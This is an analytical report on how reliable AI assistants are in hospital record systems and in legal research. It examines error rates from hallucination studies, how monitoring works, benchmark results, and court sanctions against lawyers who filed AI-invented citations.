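|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | 447 | 719 |
| Hallucinations per summary | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Inaccuracies per summary | 1.75 | 1.60 |
| Summaries with no more than one unsupported claim | 44% | 50% |

The team reviewed the pilot's errors by hand and found that most involved the order of events, confused numbers, or who had done what. Sometimes the model inferred the wrong overall plan, for example by describing tests for a lung problem as tests for a heart problem.

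These rates may be too high, because the judge can wrongly flag supported claims. Duke University's health system in North Carolina has a similar tool, called Scout, which attaches a citation to every claim. Gao, Balu and colleagues checked its answers with Stanford's prompts, but with GPT-4.1 as the judge, in *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*. They then reviewed 187 claims by hand and found that 11 of the 17 the judge had flagged as unsupported were in fact supported. If the same share of flags from Gemini, Stanford's judge, were wrong, Stanford's total of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary would fall to about 0.8. Gemini may well be a better judge, though, and 17 claims are too few for a precise correction.

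The method also makes the summaries look better than they are, because it doesn't count omissions. A summary that left out a patient's cancer could get a perfect score if everything in it matched the record. In the NOHARM benchmark, most of the severe errors were omissions.

### What the savings depend on

Stanford made the chat available to about 7,000 physicians and other senior clinicians, and 1,075 people completed the training in the first three months. Shah and colleagues report 23,000 sessions in that time, but their detailed count lists 16,427 conversations containing 23,633 answers, so the 23,000 are probably answers, not sessions. By July 2026, Shah Lab reported more than 3,400 active users and 150,000 sessions.

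Shah and colleagues value the chat at about $2.2 million a year. They start from 100 daily users who each make three queries and assume every query saves ten minutes of searching. That comes to 50 hours a day, which they multiply by a physician's median wage of $120 an hour. The models cost about $20,000 a year to run, excluding staff.

Stanford's estimate assumes that each query saves ten minutes, but nobody there measured this. Duke measured the time saved in a randomised trial in which 20 clinicians and other staff each worked through ten prepared cases, using Scout for half of them. Scout reduced the average time from 9.7 minutes to 6.0, with no loss of accuracy. If each query saved 3.6 minutes, Stanford's estimate would fall to about $800,000. *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries* found that automatic summaries in outpatient clinics saved an average of only 18 seconds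 per visit, which could have been due to chance, although clinicians who had spent the longest reading records saved 49 seconds. At 18 seconds per query, ChatEHR's time savings would be worth about $66,000 a year.

Stanford's first-year estimate of $6 million for the whole platform includes new revenue as well as savings. For example, the automation for transfers to the less intensive unit saves only about $100,000 in labour. But it supports 1,700 transfers a year, which free beds for sicker patients, and Stanford expects these transfers to bring in at least $2.4 million in extra revenue. That money goes to the hospital, so whoever pays the patients' bills may not save anything.

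### An open-weight model in Brussels

The Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, keeps the patient data and the model on its own premises. It runs Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on a $400,000 server that it also uses for other projects. *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records*, by Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, explains how the software selects the model's input.

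The software always gives the model the patient's allergies, chronic conditions, medicines and immunisations, with the date of each entry so that the model can allow for information that may be out of date. It then adds as many as 20 of the hospital's documents about the patient, stopping at 50,000 characters. It can also fetch recent documents from a regional network that connects hospitals in Brussels, and search medical literature. Beside each answer, it lists links to the documents it used.

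The model can also search the hospital's own procedures, which no public database contains, but this was the least developed part of the system. Most of the procedures were complicated files in French, and the software could not extract their tables and images. The team did not try to improve this because the collection was incomplete and less important in clinical practice. The model therefore gets far more context about the patient than about how the hospital works.

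Twenty-eight senior physicians tested the assistant for a month. Eighteen used it daily, five gave up after trying it, and the group had 482 conversations. The hospital then made it available to all physicians, nurses and students, and 1,028 people had 14,910 conversations in about five months. Roughly half of them used it at least once a week. Users mostly wanted to find a fact, summarise a record or draft a note, but in 11% of conversations they asked for help with clinical decisions.

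Physicians in the pilot rated 47 of 815 answers, or 5.8%. Once use became routine, the rate fell below 1%, with 190 ratings in five months. Griot and colleagues suspect that the pilot's volunteers were unusually keen and gave more feedback because they knew the team was studying them. Busy clinicians have little reason to rate an answer that is good enough. Feedback was also scarce elsewhere. About 5% of ChatEHR's users gave any, and Scout's pilot users rated 4.2% of their interactions.

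These few ratings cannot establish an error rate, because clinicians choose which answers to rate and may miss some errors. A positive rating also doesn't mean the answer was correct. One Brussels physician gave an answer a thumbs-up while commenting that it had misreported which eye muscles a surgeon had operated on. Griot and colleagues suggest reviewing random samples of conversations and having other models look for unsafe answers. Random samples would include errors that users had missed, but the Duke results show that people would still have to check the other models' judgments.

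### The 12% figure from Mount Sinai

In a preprint from Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues reported a much higher error rate. They tested a summary tool that Epic builds into its record software, which Stanford, Duke and Saint-Luc use. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), the tool produced 706 summaries and used an average of 5.8% of the available notes for each.

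The 12% is a share of individual claims, not of summaries or patients. An automated detector split 671 of the summaries into 40,452 claims and flagged 11.79% of them as hallucinations, or about seven of the 60 claims in an average summary. Most summaries probably contain at least one flagged claim, so a doctor who expected only one bad summary in eight would trust them far too much.

It is less certain how many of the flagged claims were wrong. At Mount Sinai, the detector and the physicians agreed on 96.95% of 295 claims, disagreeing on only nine. But agreement can be high even when most flags are false alarms. Duke's judge agreed with human reviewers on 94% of claims despite mostly false flags, because the great majority of claims were easy ones that the record supported. If all nine disagreements at Mount Sinai were false alarms, the true hallucination rate would be about 9%, and if all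 nine were hallucinations that the detector missed, it would be about 15%. This range is based on just five summaries.

The 5.8% figure is harder to interpret. Hospital staff write many routine notes and often repeat earlier text, so a good summary may not need most of them. But the tool does not seem to have picked out a stable set of essential facts. When it generated a summary again, the two versions had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs. New notes may have arrived between some attempts, but probably not enough to explain so much variation.

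In a survey, 97.8% of clinicians found the tool easy to use and 45.9% felt comfortable relying on it with little checking. If even 9% of the tool's claims are unsupported, 45.9% is worryingly high, although Yesil Science interprets that figure as a sign of distrust.

### Long records, copied errors and unwritten facts

A model with access to the full record can read the doctors' notes, which the NHS study lacked. But *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* reports that one in five patients arrives at hospital with a record about as long as *Moby Dick* (206,000 words). The Brussels limit of 50,000 characters allows roughly 8,000 words, or 4% of such a record.

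Early tools could read even less text. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes an Epic tool based on the original GPT-4 that could handle only 8,192 tokens, including its answer. Models can now take much more text, but longer inputs cost more. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Scout query on a patient's whole history had a median cost of $1.51, compared with $0.13 for the last 30 days. Duke replaced the whole-history option with a two-year one, so a search will miss an operation from five years ago unless the user enters earlier dates by hand or a note from the last two years mentions it. Prices are falling quickly, so this constraint may not last.

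Stanford can cover the whole record by splitting it into pieces, but splitting may cause other errors. If one piece contains the start of a treatment and another contains the end, the model has to infer their order from partial results. This could explain some of the mistakes about the order of events, although Shah and colleagues did not test this.

A longer record also gives the model more old mistakes to repeat. *Mount Sinai Study* (Pennic, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers put false medical claims into realistic hospital notes and other text, then tested nine models with more than a million prompts. The models often repeated the claims, such as advice that patients with bleeding should drink cold milk. Stanford's instructions may make this worse, because a model that must rely only on the notes has less scope to question them. Scout sometimes cited outdated notes even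 when newer ones contradicted them.

Some of the mistakes in records will come from AI. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) added AI-written notes to hospital records that predate language models. Some of these notes mentioned possible diagnoses that nothing else in the record supported, and models repeated these diagnoses in later summaries. Standard measures of summary quality did not detect the problem. Stanford's check would probably miss it too, because it compares the summary with the record, which now contains the unsupported diagnosis.

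Other facts never reach the record, so a check against it cannot distinguish them from invention. In Brussels, a physician reported a hallucination because the assistant had stated that the medical team was considering palliative care. This was not in the notes, but the physician added that it was true. The model had presumably inferred it from how ill the patient was. Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* summarises a comparison of discharge summaries for 100 hospital stays, in which doctors' summaries were just as likely as a model's to contain statements with no basis in the notes. The researchers suggest that some doctors were adding information that nobody had recorded.

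### Monitoring a model that is open to any question

Hospitals have long used predictive AI for single jobs such as detecting sepsis. These models learn from a particular group of patients and become less accurate as patients and treatments change, so a hospital can monitor each model on its job. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, argue that this approach does not work for general-purpose models. Developers did not train them for a specific clinical task or population, so nobody can predict where they will get worse. Staff also keep finding new tasks for them, and a hospital could not monitor each task separately even if it knew about them all.

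Kellogg and colleagues propose monitoring the abilities that tasks share, such as summarising, extracting facts or translating. They imagine a hospital that uses one model to summarise hospital stays, write up consultations and draft discharge instructions. Each task produces too few reports of missing information to reveal a pattern. When the hospital combines the reports, it finds that the omissions occur when the input exceeds a certain length. It can then shorten the input for all three tasks. Automated checks would screen large numbers of answers, and people would review those the checks flagged.

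The proposal is somewhat attractive for a system like ChatEHR, because a hospital could never write and maintain 849 separate tests. But Kellogg and colleagues have not tried it in a hospital. They say that many of the measures still need validation and that very risky tasks would probably need their own monitoring as well.

Sorting the queries is also difficult. When Stanford used a model to sort them by type of language task, clinicians agreed with its choices only 69.5% of the time. "Summarize this patient's medical history" counted as summarising, but "What is this patient's medical history?" counted as answering a question, although both ask for the same thing. User feedback was 67.3% positive for summarising and 77.3% positive for answering questions.

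An error at Duke shows why a hospital may need both kinds of monitoring. In April 2026, clinicians testing a prompt for discharge summaries noticed that the model sometimes misread doses in the notes and added them up wrongly. The totals looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how doctors write such notes could spot the mistake. A general check of summarising ability might easily have missed it. The team caught the error before any wrong total entered a patient's record. Duke then changed the prompt to tell the model to copy medication details word for word and never to calculate doses, and later extended that instruction to every Scout user.

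Duke now requires more evidence for a prompt as more people use it. A clinician can save a prompt for personal use without further approval but must check every answer. Before the clinician can share it with up to about five people, a local team must test it on at least five patients and find it more than 85% successful. For up to about 20 people, the team must evaluate at least 30 answers and submit the results for central review. Prompts approved for the whole health system undergo continuous automated checks. Yeh and colleagues note that nobody has independently validated these thresholds.

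By August 2026, Duke's staff had saved 752 prompts, of which two were approved for the whole system. Saved prompts accounted for only 19% of Scout's 80,465 tasks. Clinicians wrote or pasted in the prompts for the rest, so most of the tool's use never went through this review. Scout logs every request and answer, so Duke can trace the users affected by an error once someone has found it.

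## General models and specialist tools in legal research

Lawyers, like hospitals, choose between general models and specialist tools. A legal answer, though, has to rest on a statute, regulation or court decision that anyone can look up. For the answer to be dependable, that authority must exist, still be good law, apply in the right jurisdiction and support the claim. Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested legal research tools in 2024 and found answers that failed each of these requirements (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2025).

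Westlaw's tool referred to a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist. Lexis+ AI relied on a case called *Arturo D.* to explain when Californian police may search a car for the driver's papers, and cited in support the decision that had overturned *Arturo D.* Another Westlaw answer stated that, according to the Supreme Court, a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has got part of the money back, when the court had held the opposite.

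Ask Practical Law AI made the error over jurisdiction. In spring 2024 it answered that the law could stop people under a domestic violence restraining order from buying a gun in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals region covering Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. A federal statute barred such people from having guns, but the region's appeals court had held it unconstitutional, and the article the tool cited explained this. The answer became correct in June 2024, when the Supreme Court reversed that ruling.

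A lawyer can catch the factual error by looking up the invented paragraph and finding that it doesn't exist. Catching the context error in the answer about guns requires knowing which court's rulings apply. Judges have sanctioned lawyers for citing invented cases, but a real case that doesn't support the claim is harder to spot because the link leads to an actual case.

### The Stanford study of 2024 tools

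Magesh and colleagues used 202 questions, which they registered before the test so that they could not pick ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, some of them from practice material for the bar exam. Seventy had answers that depended on place or time, for example because appeals courts disagreed. Thirty were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 contained a false premise. One of these was a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach someone's solar panels.

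The three specialist tools came from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which have long dominated American legal research, and all three used retrieval. For comparison, the team also put the questions to GPT-4, which could not look anything up. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. Refusals and true answers without sources counted as incomplete.

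By this definition, Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research on 33%. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* gives GPT-4's rate as 43%. Ask Practical Law AI had about the same rate as Lexis+ AI, but only because it gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions. Nearly half of its other answers were hallucinations. It searched only practice guides written by Thomson Reuters's lawyers, not cases or statutes.

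An answer counted as a failure if it contained a single false statement, so Westlaw's tool, with answers averaging 350 words, had more chances to fail than Lexis+ AI, which averaged 219. An answer that was true but incomplete counted as correct. GPT-4 was also at a disadvantage because its instructions told it not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which may have encouraged it to guess. Westlaw's tool appears to have run on GPT-4 too, so the ten-point gap between the two is a rough measure of what the database and surrounding software added. The study does not show how a specialist tool would compare with a general model that can search.

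The vendors had promised much more. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval cut hallucinations to nearly zero. Much of the disagreement is about what "hallucination" means. LexisNexis meant that the linked documents exist, and one Thomson Reuters executive also seemed to use the word only for invented cases, statutes and regulations. After the test, LexisNexis released a new version of its tool and explained that it was promising real citations, not perfection. This promise is coherent but weak, since a tool could meet that standard by citing the same irrelevant case in every answer. Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to its Westlaw tool and granted it only after the team had published its first results.

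The team chose hard questions because those are the ones lawyers most need to research. It does not present its rates as estimates for everyday use, since only the vendors know what lawyers actually ask.

### How retrieval goes wrong in law

Most retrieval software looks for text that resembles the question. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool returned *Luther v. Locke*, a real case. The short order in that case uses the word "judge" nine times and the plaintiff is called William Luther, which is probably why the search retrieved it. The model then presented the order as one of Wilgarten's notable opinions, although Judge Brinkema had written it and hardly anyone had cited it.

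Similar wording is a particularly poor guide to relevance in law. A decision stays in the database after a higher court overrules it, and its text does not change. A general rule may match the question better than the exception that applies. Even choosing what to search for can require legal analysis. One exam question asked whether a court should dismiss a claim over a fatal plane crash. Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, although the issue was negligence.

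Even when a tool retrieves the right documents, its model can misread them, for instance by mistaking a party's argument for the court's ruling. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI, and reasoning errors to 28%. For Westlaw's tool the figures were 20% and 61%, so better retrieval would have helped it much less.

Westlaw's design may also have hidden some errors. Its database marks overruled cases with a red flag, and Magesh and colleagues never saw the AI tool cite a flagged case. But the tool sometimes repeated law from an overruled case without citing anything. The researchers suspect that the software added citations after the model had written its answer and left out the flagged ones. If so, lawyers had no citation to check for the claims most likely to be wrong.

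### Lawyers, ChatGPT and three specialist products

By 2025 general chatbots could search the web, which removed GPT-4's main disadvantage. That October, *VLAIR*, by the AI-testing company Vals AI, compared ChatGPT with three specialist products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Large law firms, including Paul Weiss and Reed Smith, supplied reference answers and 200 questions typical of private practice, one of which Vals later dropped because it named the wrong jurisdiction. Lawyers at an American firm answered the same questions and could use any research tool except generative AI.

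At least two lawyers or law librarians marked each answer without knowing where it came from. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the sources 40% and presentation 10%. The lawyers who were tested scored 69% overall. The AI products scored 74% to 78%, and Counsel Stack scored highest. On accuracy alone, ChatGPT scored 80%, the same as the average for the specialist products, but it scored six points below their average on sources.

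The markers gave each answer up to three points for accuracy, so 80% is an average share of points, and an answer could lose one point for a fairly minor mistake. The share of answers with some error could therefore be well above or below the roughly one in five that LLRX infers from these figures.

The lawyers lost some points because their answers were brief. They scored 18% on whether the Federal Trade Commission can regulate non-profit organisations because they barely explained the exceptions, while every AI product scored at least 80%. The omission matters, though in practice a client could have asked them to elaborate.

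The best-known specialist tools are missing from the results. Legal Tech Monitor reports that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part and that vLex withdrew its product, Vincent AI, before publication. vLex said the benchmark was not designed for enterprise tools. Vals lets any vendor withdraw before the results appear, so the published scores may overstate how well specialist products perform as a group. At least one participant is a Vals customer.

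LLRX describes a randomised trial with 127 law students. Those using Vincent AI made about as many hallucinated claims as those using no AI. Those using o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model without retrieval, produced better analysis but introduced hallucinations.

Scores in the Vals comparison were 14 points lower on average when a question involved more than one jurisdiction. ChatGPT was the only participant that did no worse on these questions. There were only 14 of them, so this is weak evidence. More importantly, Vals told every participant where to look, with instructions such as "Search California primary law", which made it much harder to answer from the wrong state's law.

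### The models of 2026

Vals has since built a harder test. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) put 413 questions about American law to 13 models released between February and June 2026. Fifteen practising attorneys wrote and reviewed the questions. The models could search the web and a free database of court decisions, and had up to three hours for each question. An answer passed only if it met every item on a checklist, which averaged about nine items, and its links led to the authorities it cited.

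The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 42.9% of the questions, although it earned 85.4% of the available points. Most of its failed answers must therefore have been largely right, but across all the models, 41% of the failures missed an item of the highest weight, such as the central legal conclusion.

Models did far better when they could look things up. Without tools, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 8.7% of the questions, and the weakest model with tools beat the strongest without them. But longer searches did not make a model better. Kimi K2.6 used its tools 112 times per question, about four times as often as Claude, and passed 15.5%.

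Scores have risen since. On 5 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led the test's public leaderboard, Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), with 55.8%. Claude Fable 5.1 and two other models each scored 55.3%, a difference of one question on the 208-question test set. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 43.8% on the same leaderboard, so the best result rose by 12 points in well under a year. Newer models are not always better. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.4%, below the older GPT-5.6 Sol at 48.1%. These results do not include the strongest models released later in November.

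No lawyers took this test. Lawyers in the Vals comparison lost points for leaving things out, so they might have failed many of the checklists too.

The models did worst when they had to reconcile several authorities, such as conflicting precedents or the laws of different states. In Drozdov and colleagues' results, answers to such questions passed 20.4% of the time, compared with 29.9% for other questions, and every model did worse on them. Answers to questions that compared jurisdictions passed 21.5% of the time, but there were only 48 such questions. On the November leaderboard, family law had the lowest average of any field, at 15.9%, and health law the highest, at 48.8%. American family law is mostly state law, which may partly explain its low average, but Vals does not report results for state and federal questions separately.

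### Surveys of fifty states

General models have been weak on local law for some time. LLRX cites a test in which 2024 models, given the same legal scenarios, hallucinated 45% of the time for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. On Feng's Medicaid questions, much newer models working without documents still gave one state's figure when asked about another.

A national employer's lawyer may need to know which of the fifty states have a particular rule. Westlaw and LexisNexis both sell AI tools for surveying state laws in this way. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested these tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance, using a benchmark introduced in *AI for Statutory Simplification* (2025). The benchmark's correct answers come from a survey that government attorneys spend about six months compiling every year.

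The team also tested STARA, a research tool some team members had helped develop. STARA goes through a state's code provision by provision, adds the definitions and cross-references each provision depends on, and uses a language model to check whether the provision answers the question.

| Tool | Questions answered correctly | Share of true "yes" answers found | Share of its "yes" answers that were right |
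|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 91% | 50% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 29% | 69% |
| STARA | 83% | 87% | 76% |
| STARA, after corrections | 92% | 89% | 94% |

Westlaw's tool did not score much better than the 50% it would have got by answering "yes" every time. It tended to find provisions on the right topic that did not contain the rule. Asked which states can deduct food-stamp debts from unemployment benefits, the tool wrongly named 20, in some cases because the state allowed deductions for child support. Its query box accepts only 300 characters, so the team had to cut most of the background from each question, which may have lowered its score.

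Lexis+ AI accepted the full background but missed most of the states that had a given rule. When the team repeated 24 of its questions, asking about three states at once instead of all fifty, half of the answers changed and accuracy rose from 66% to 83%. A lawyer who uses the tool as advertised, for all fifty states at once, may therefore get a worse answer than one who splits the question.

The corrected figures for STARA come from a check of its 181 apparent false alarms. In 135 of them, STARA was right and the government's attorneys had overlooked the provision. An organisation that scored the tool against its own experts' survey would have counted these correct findings as errors. The team did not correct the commercial tools' scores in the same way. Lexis+ AI might not have gained from such a correction, because it probably missed many of the same provisions as the attorneys.

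### What the tests leave out

One sample question in Legal Research Bench concerns a Virginia haulage company that leases two refrigerated trailers. The compressors fail, the manufacturer goes bankrupt, and the company stops paying the leasing firm. Under Virginia law the company has to keep paying, because in this kind of lease the duty to pay does not depend on the condition of the goods once the customer has accepted them. Five of the 13 models got full marks on this question.

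A lawyer advising the company would need to know much more. The company may want to keep the trailers or to get out of the lease as cheaply as possible. The lawyer's firm may have argued the opposite side of the same point for another client. The local judge may be known for pushing such disputes towards settlement. If the leasing firm vouched for the trailers in an email before the company accepted them, that could change the legal answer itself.

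Drozdov and colleagues left out strategy, negotiation and client counselling because all-or-nothing marking needs questions with one right answer. The earlier Vals comparison allowed no follow-up questions or added background, and one of its questions shows how much an unstated fact can matter. It asked about remedies in California "if a sponsor sells through an unlicensed broker". The lawyers understood that this was about selling securities and scored 100%. The AI products scored between 3% and 80%, in some cases because they took it to be about real estate. The firm that wrote the question presumably deals with financial sponsors regularly and may not have realised that the word needed explaining.

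Other tests do supply the documents for a matter. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* consists of 120 tasks from the legal AI company Harvey. In a public example, the model is given an internal memo and the contracts of a company that is up for sale, and has to write a report on the contracts. Work earns credit only if it meets every criterion and contains no serious hallucination. Astra for Law 6.2 leads with 20.8%, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra with 15.0%, while Claude Fable 5.2 scores 7.2%. All three meet more than 90% of the individual criteria.

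*OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research* (Riley, 2026) describes the first version of Astra for Law as a configuration of GPT-6, so version 6.2 is presumably GPT-6.2 Astra with legal additions. If so, this is close to a comparison of the same model with and without a specialist layer, which is still missing in medicine. However, the gap is about seven tasks out of 120, so it could be due to chance.

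These scores do not measure how much the client's file helps, because no system attempted the tasks without it. A law firm could measure this on its closed matters by running the same model twice, once with the file and once with only the legal question. The lawyer who handled the matter would then mark both answers without knowing which was which.

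## False citations in court filings and in a report to a government

The tests of legal research tools record errors that no client or judge relied on. When a lawyer signs a court filing, however, an opposing lawyer and a judge then read it. If the filing cites an invented case, the judge often explains in an order who used the AI, who should have checked its work and who noticed the mistake.

Lawyers have had plenty of warning that AI models make up citations. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes the best-known early case, from 2023, in which a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. By 2026, some of the lawyers in trouble for false citations worked at firms that had rules against them.

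### A firm with a policy and trained staff

On 22 January 2026, Richard Rollo of Richards, Layton & Finger filed a brief in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which handles the state's corporate disputes. The case was about the advance payment of legal fees. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Rollo chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was leading its trial of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool that the firm had not approved for general use. He used it to help draft and condense his arguments.

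The firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to check anything AI produced for mistakes and gaps, and the firm had already trained more than 200 employees in AI ethics. A junior attorney and a paralegal checked the brief's citations. But Rollo, the experienced lawyer in this case, did not verify the authorities himself or recheck the citations after the other two had finished.

The opposing lawyers found the errors within five days. The day after their reply, according to the judge, Lori Will, in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.* (2026), Rollo's side admitted using AI, blamed an oversight in the paralegal's review and filed a corrected brief. The new brief removed the quotation marks around false statements of law but kept the statements. It still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil* for the principle that fiduciaries, such as company directors, almost always have a personal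 financial stake in the company's success. *Perconti* is about spending corporate funds for personal benefit and contains no such principle.

The opposing lawyers checked the correction too, and reported the remaining errors along with similar ones in other briefs. Rollo's side replied that the authorities were real and supported its arguments. It also complained that the opposing lawyers should have discussed the matter privately before telling the court. Will answered that lawyers have nothing to negotiate when one of them has submitted false citations.

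In November 2026 Will ordered Rollo to pay $2,500 but did not penalise the firm. Under the court's rules, a firm shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations except in exceptional circumstances, and she accepted that the firm's policy and training met that exception. This gives other firms a good reason to adopt a policy, whether or not it prevents errors. The case can't show that the policy was useless, because judges would have had no reason to write about errors it prevented in other briefs.

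### Two sides that both cited invented cases

*Tom Withers, III v. City of Aberdeen* is a federal case in Mississippi in which Withers, a Louisiana lawyer, sued the city over legal fees. In late 2025 the city's lawyers cited four cases that did not exist, and Withers's lawyers cited two. Judge Sharion Aycock's court discovered this when it reviewed the briefs and could not find the cases. All four lawyers learned of the problem from her order of 10 December.

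On each side, a lead lawyer from another state had written the briefs, and a Mississippi lawyer had joined as the local counsel that the court's rules require. Each of these four lawyers could have caught the errors.

| Lawyer | Check that should have worked | Why it failed | Sanction in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City's lead lawyer | Her firm's policy required lawyers to verify AI output | She ignored it, although she was a partner | $3,500 fine, two-year ban from the court |
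| City's local counsel | Reading the filings before they went out under his signature | He let the lead lawyer add his signature and never saw them | $1,000 fine, removal from the case |
| Withers's lead lawyer | Her own review, since she worked alone and had no AI policy | She did not look up the cases | $2,500 fine, two-year ban, a course on AI |
| Withers's local counsel | Reviewing the drafts she received | She discussed their substance but did not check the citations | $1,000 fine, removal from the case |

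The city's lead lawyer had used research software built for the places where her firm usually practised. She generally worked in Texas, Louisiana and Florida, and this was her only Mississippi case. Aycock found that she knew the software was not designed to produce Mississippi cases and used it anyway. The firm might have got excellent results by testing the tool on its ordinary work, but it would have learned little about how the tool would perform on a Mississippi case.

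Withers's lead lawyer said she had not known that AI could invent cases, but Aycock did not believe her. In March 2026, two months after apologising at a hearing, the lawyer filed two documents in a Louisiana bankruptcy court that again cited nonexistent authorities. By then she knew of the danger, so ignorance can't have been the main problem.

Neither side noticed the other's invented cases. Withers's lead lawyer used AI to draft a response to the city's main brief, apparently without looking up the fake case the brief cited. To answer a brief, a lawyer normally has to read the cases it relies on. This protection against false citations will weaken if lawyers on both sides leave the reading to software.

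The clients suffered as well. Aycock cancelled the trial and removed all four lawyers, and Withers and the city had 60 days to find new ones.

### Local counsel and last-minute drafts

In a similar case, a federal court in Delaware treated the local lawyer more leniently. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a magistrate judge found three lawyers in breach of professional conduct rules over a brief that cited AI-generated authorities. Again, the court discovered the errors. The judge issued $3,000 sanctions against two of the lawyers but spared their local counsel, who had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors.

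The two Mississippi local lawyers also accepted responsibility but were still fined. Another federal judge chose a middle course in January 2026. eDiscovery Today's *Case Citation Hallucinations Lead to Different Sanctions for Each Lawyer* (2026) reports that Judge Kearney ordered a local lawyer to send the court's decision and his own AI policy to a local bar association, as a reminder that local counsel have an independent duty to check.

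Local counsel should be good at catching context errors if they have time to read the brief, because they know the state's law and its judges. A Mississippi lawyer would have been more likely than a Texan to wonder why the Mississippi cases in the city's two briefs were unfamiliar. But a local lawyer who receives a brief an hour before the deadline can do little more than sign it. Sending drafts a few days earlier costs nothing and would probably help more than buying a better research tool.

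### The duty to verify

In American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies under Rule 11 that, after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments have support in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it. Delaware's Court of Chancery has a similar rule. Judges hold that a lawyer cannot delegate this duty. Will wrote that relying on a paralegal does not fulfil it, "much less on an artificial intelligence program". In a patent company's lawsuit against Overstock, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas required every lawyer listed on the signature blocks to explain why it should not sanction them for unchecked AI citations.

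Stating the law correctly does not excuse citing fake cases. The city's lead lawyer in Mississippi stressed that the legal points she had cited fake cases for were correct. Aycock gave her no credit for this, quoting an earlier judgment that called such an outcome a "stroke of pure luck".

How a lawyer responds when false citations are discovered also matters. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that in June 2026 a federal appeals court suspended two immigration lawyers over nonexistent cases and fabricated quotations that had later been "defended as mere typos". Aycock's order cites another appeals court, which said it would probably have imposed lesser sanctions on a lawyer who had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. Rewarding candour makes sense, because a lawyer who expects the same punishment either way has less reason to own up. But a lawyer who owns up may still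 face sanctions. When a lawyer in a patent case told the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware that his use of AI had put errors in a brief, the court ordered him to explain in writing why it should not sanction him.

England's High Court has gone further and asked what lawyers' superiors are doing to prevent false citations. In June 2025 it decided two cases together as *Ayinde*. In the first, a claim against a London council, a barrister cited five cases that did not exist, and the council's lawyers noticed when they could not find them. In the second, a claim against a Qatari bank, 18 of the 45 cited authorities were invented. The client had done the research with AI, and his solicitor had relied on it.

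The court held that guidance alone was not enough to prevent the misuse of AI. It called for "practical and effective measures" from leaders of the profession, such as the heads of barristers' chambers, the managing partners of law firms and the regulators. It warned that in future cases it would ask whether they had met those responsibilities.

Rollo's firm had already taken several such measures when he filed his brief, and he was helping to lead them. But nobody had to confirm before filing that a named person had opened each cited case and compared it with the final text. A managing partner could require this confirmation for every brief without first finding out which ones were written with AI.

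Lawyers may also cite false cases after using AI without much thought. In November 2026 the *Guardian* reported that a senior prosecutor had cited an imaginary case to the High Court, in an article quoted in the blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026). The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI response to an internet search. A firm that restricts chatbots but allows web searches would be exposed to the same mistake.

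### Why the number of known cases is not an error rate

Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about hallucinated material. It contained 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). This total does not show how often legal AI fails, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI.

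The count also leaves out errors that nobody caught. A false citation enters the database only if it gets past its author, an opponent or judge notices it, and the judge discusses it in a decision that Charlotin or one of his contributors can find. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin says he generally includes only decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, though he makes exceptions for some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. He doesn't attempt to track all fake citations.

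The number of known cases isn't enough to calculate an error rate, which also depends on how many filings people used AI for and what share of the faulty ones courts caught. Robert's figures for 2026 add up to 1,390 cases. Consider two invented scenarios in which each case represents one faulty filing. If people had used AI for a million filings and courts had caught every faulty one, the error rate would be about 0.14%. If they had used it for 100,000 filings and courts had caught one faulty filing in ten, it would be 13.9%.

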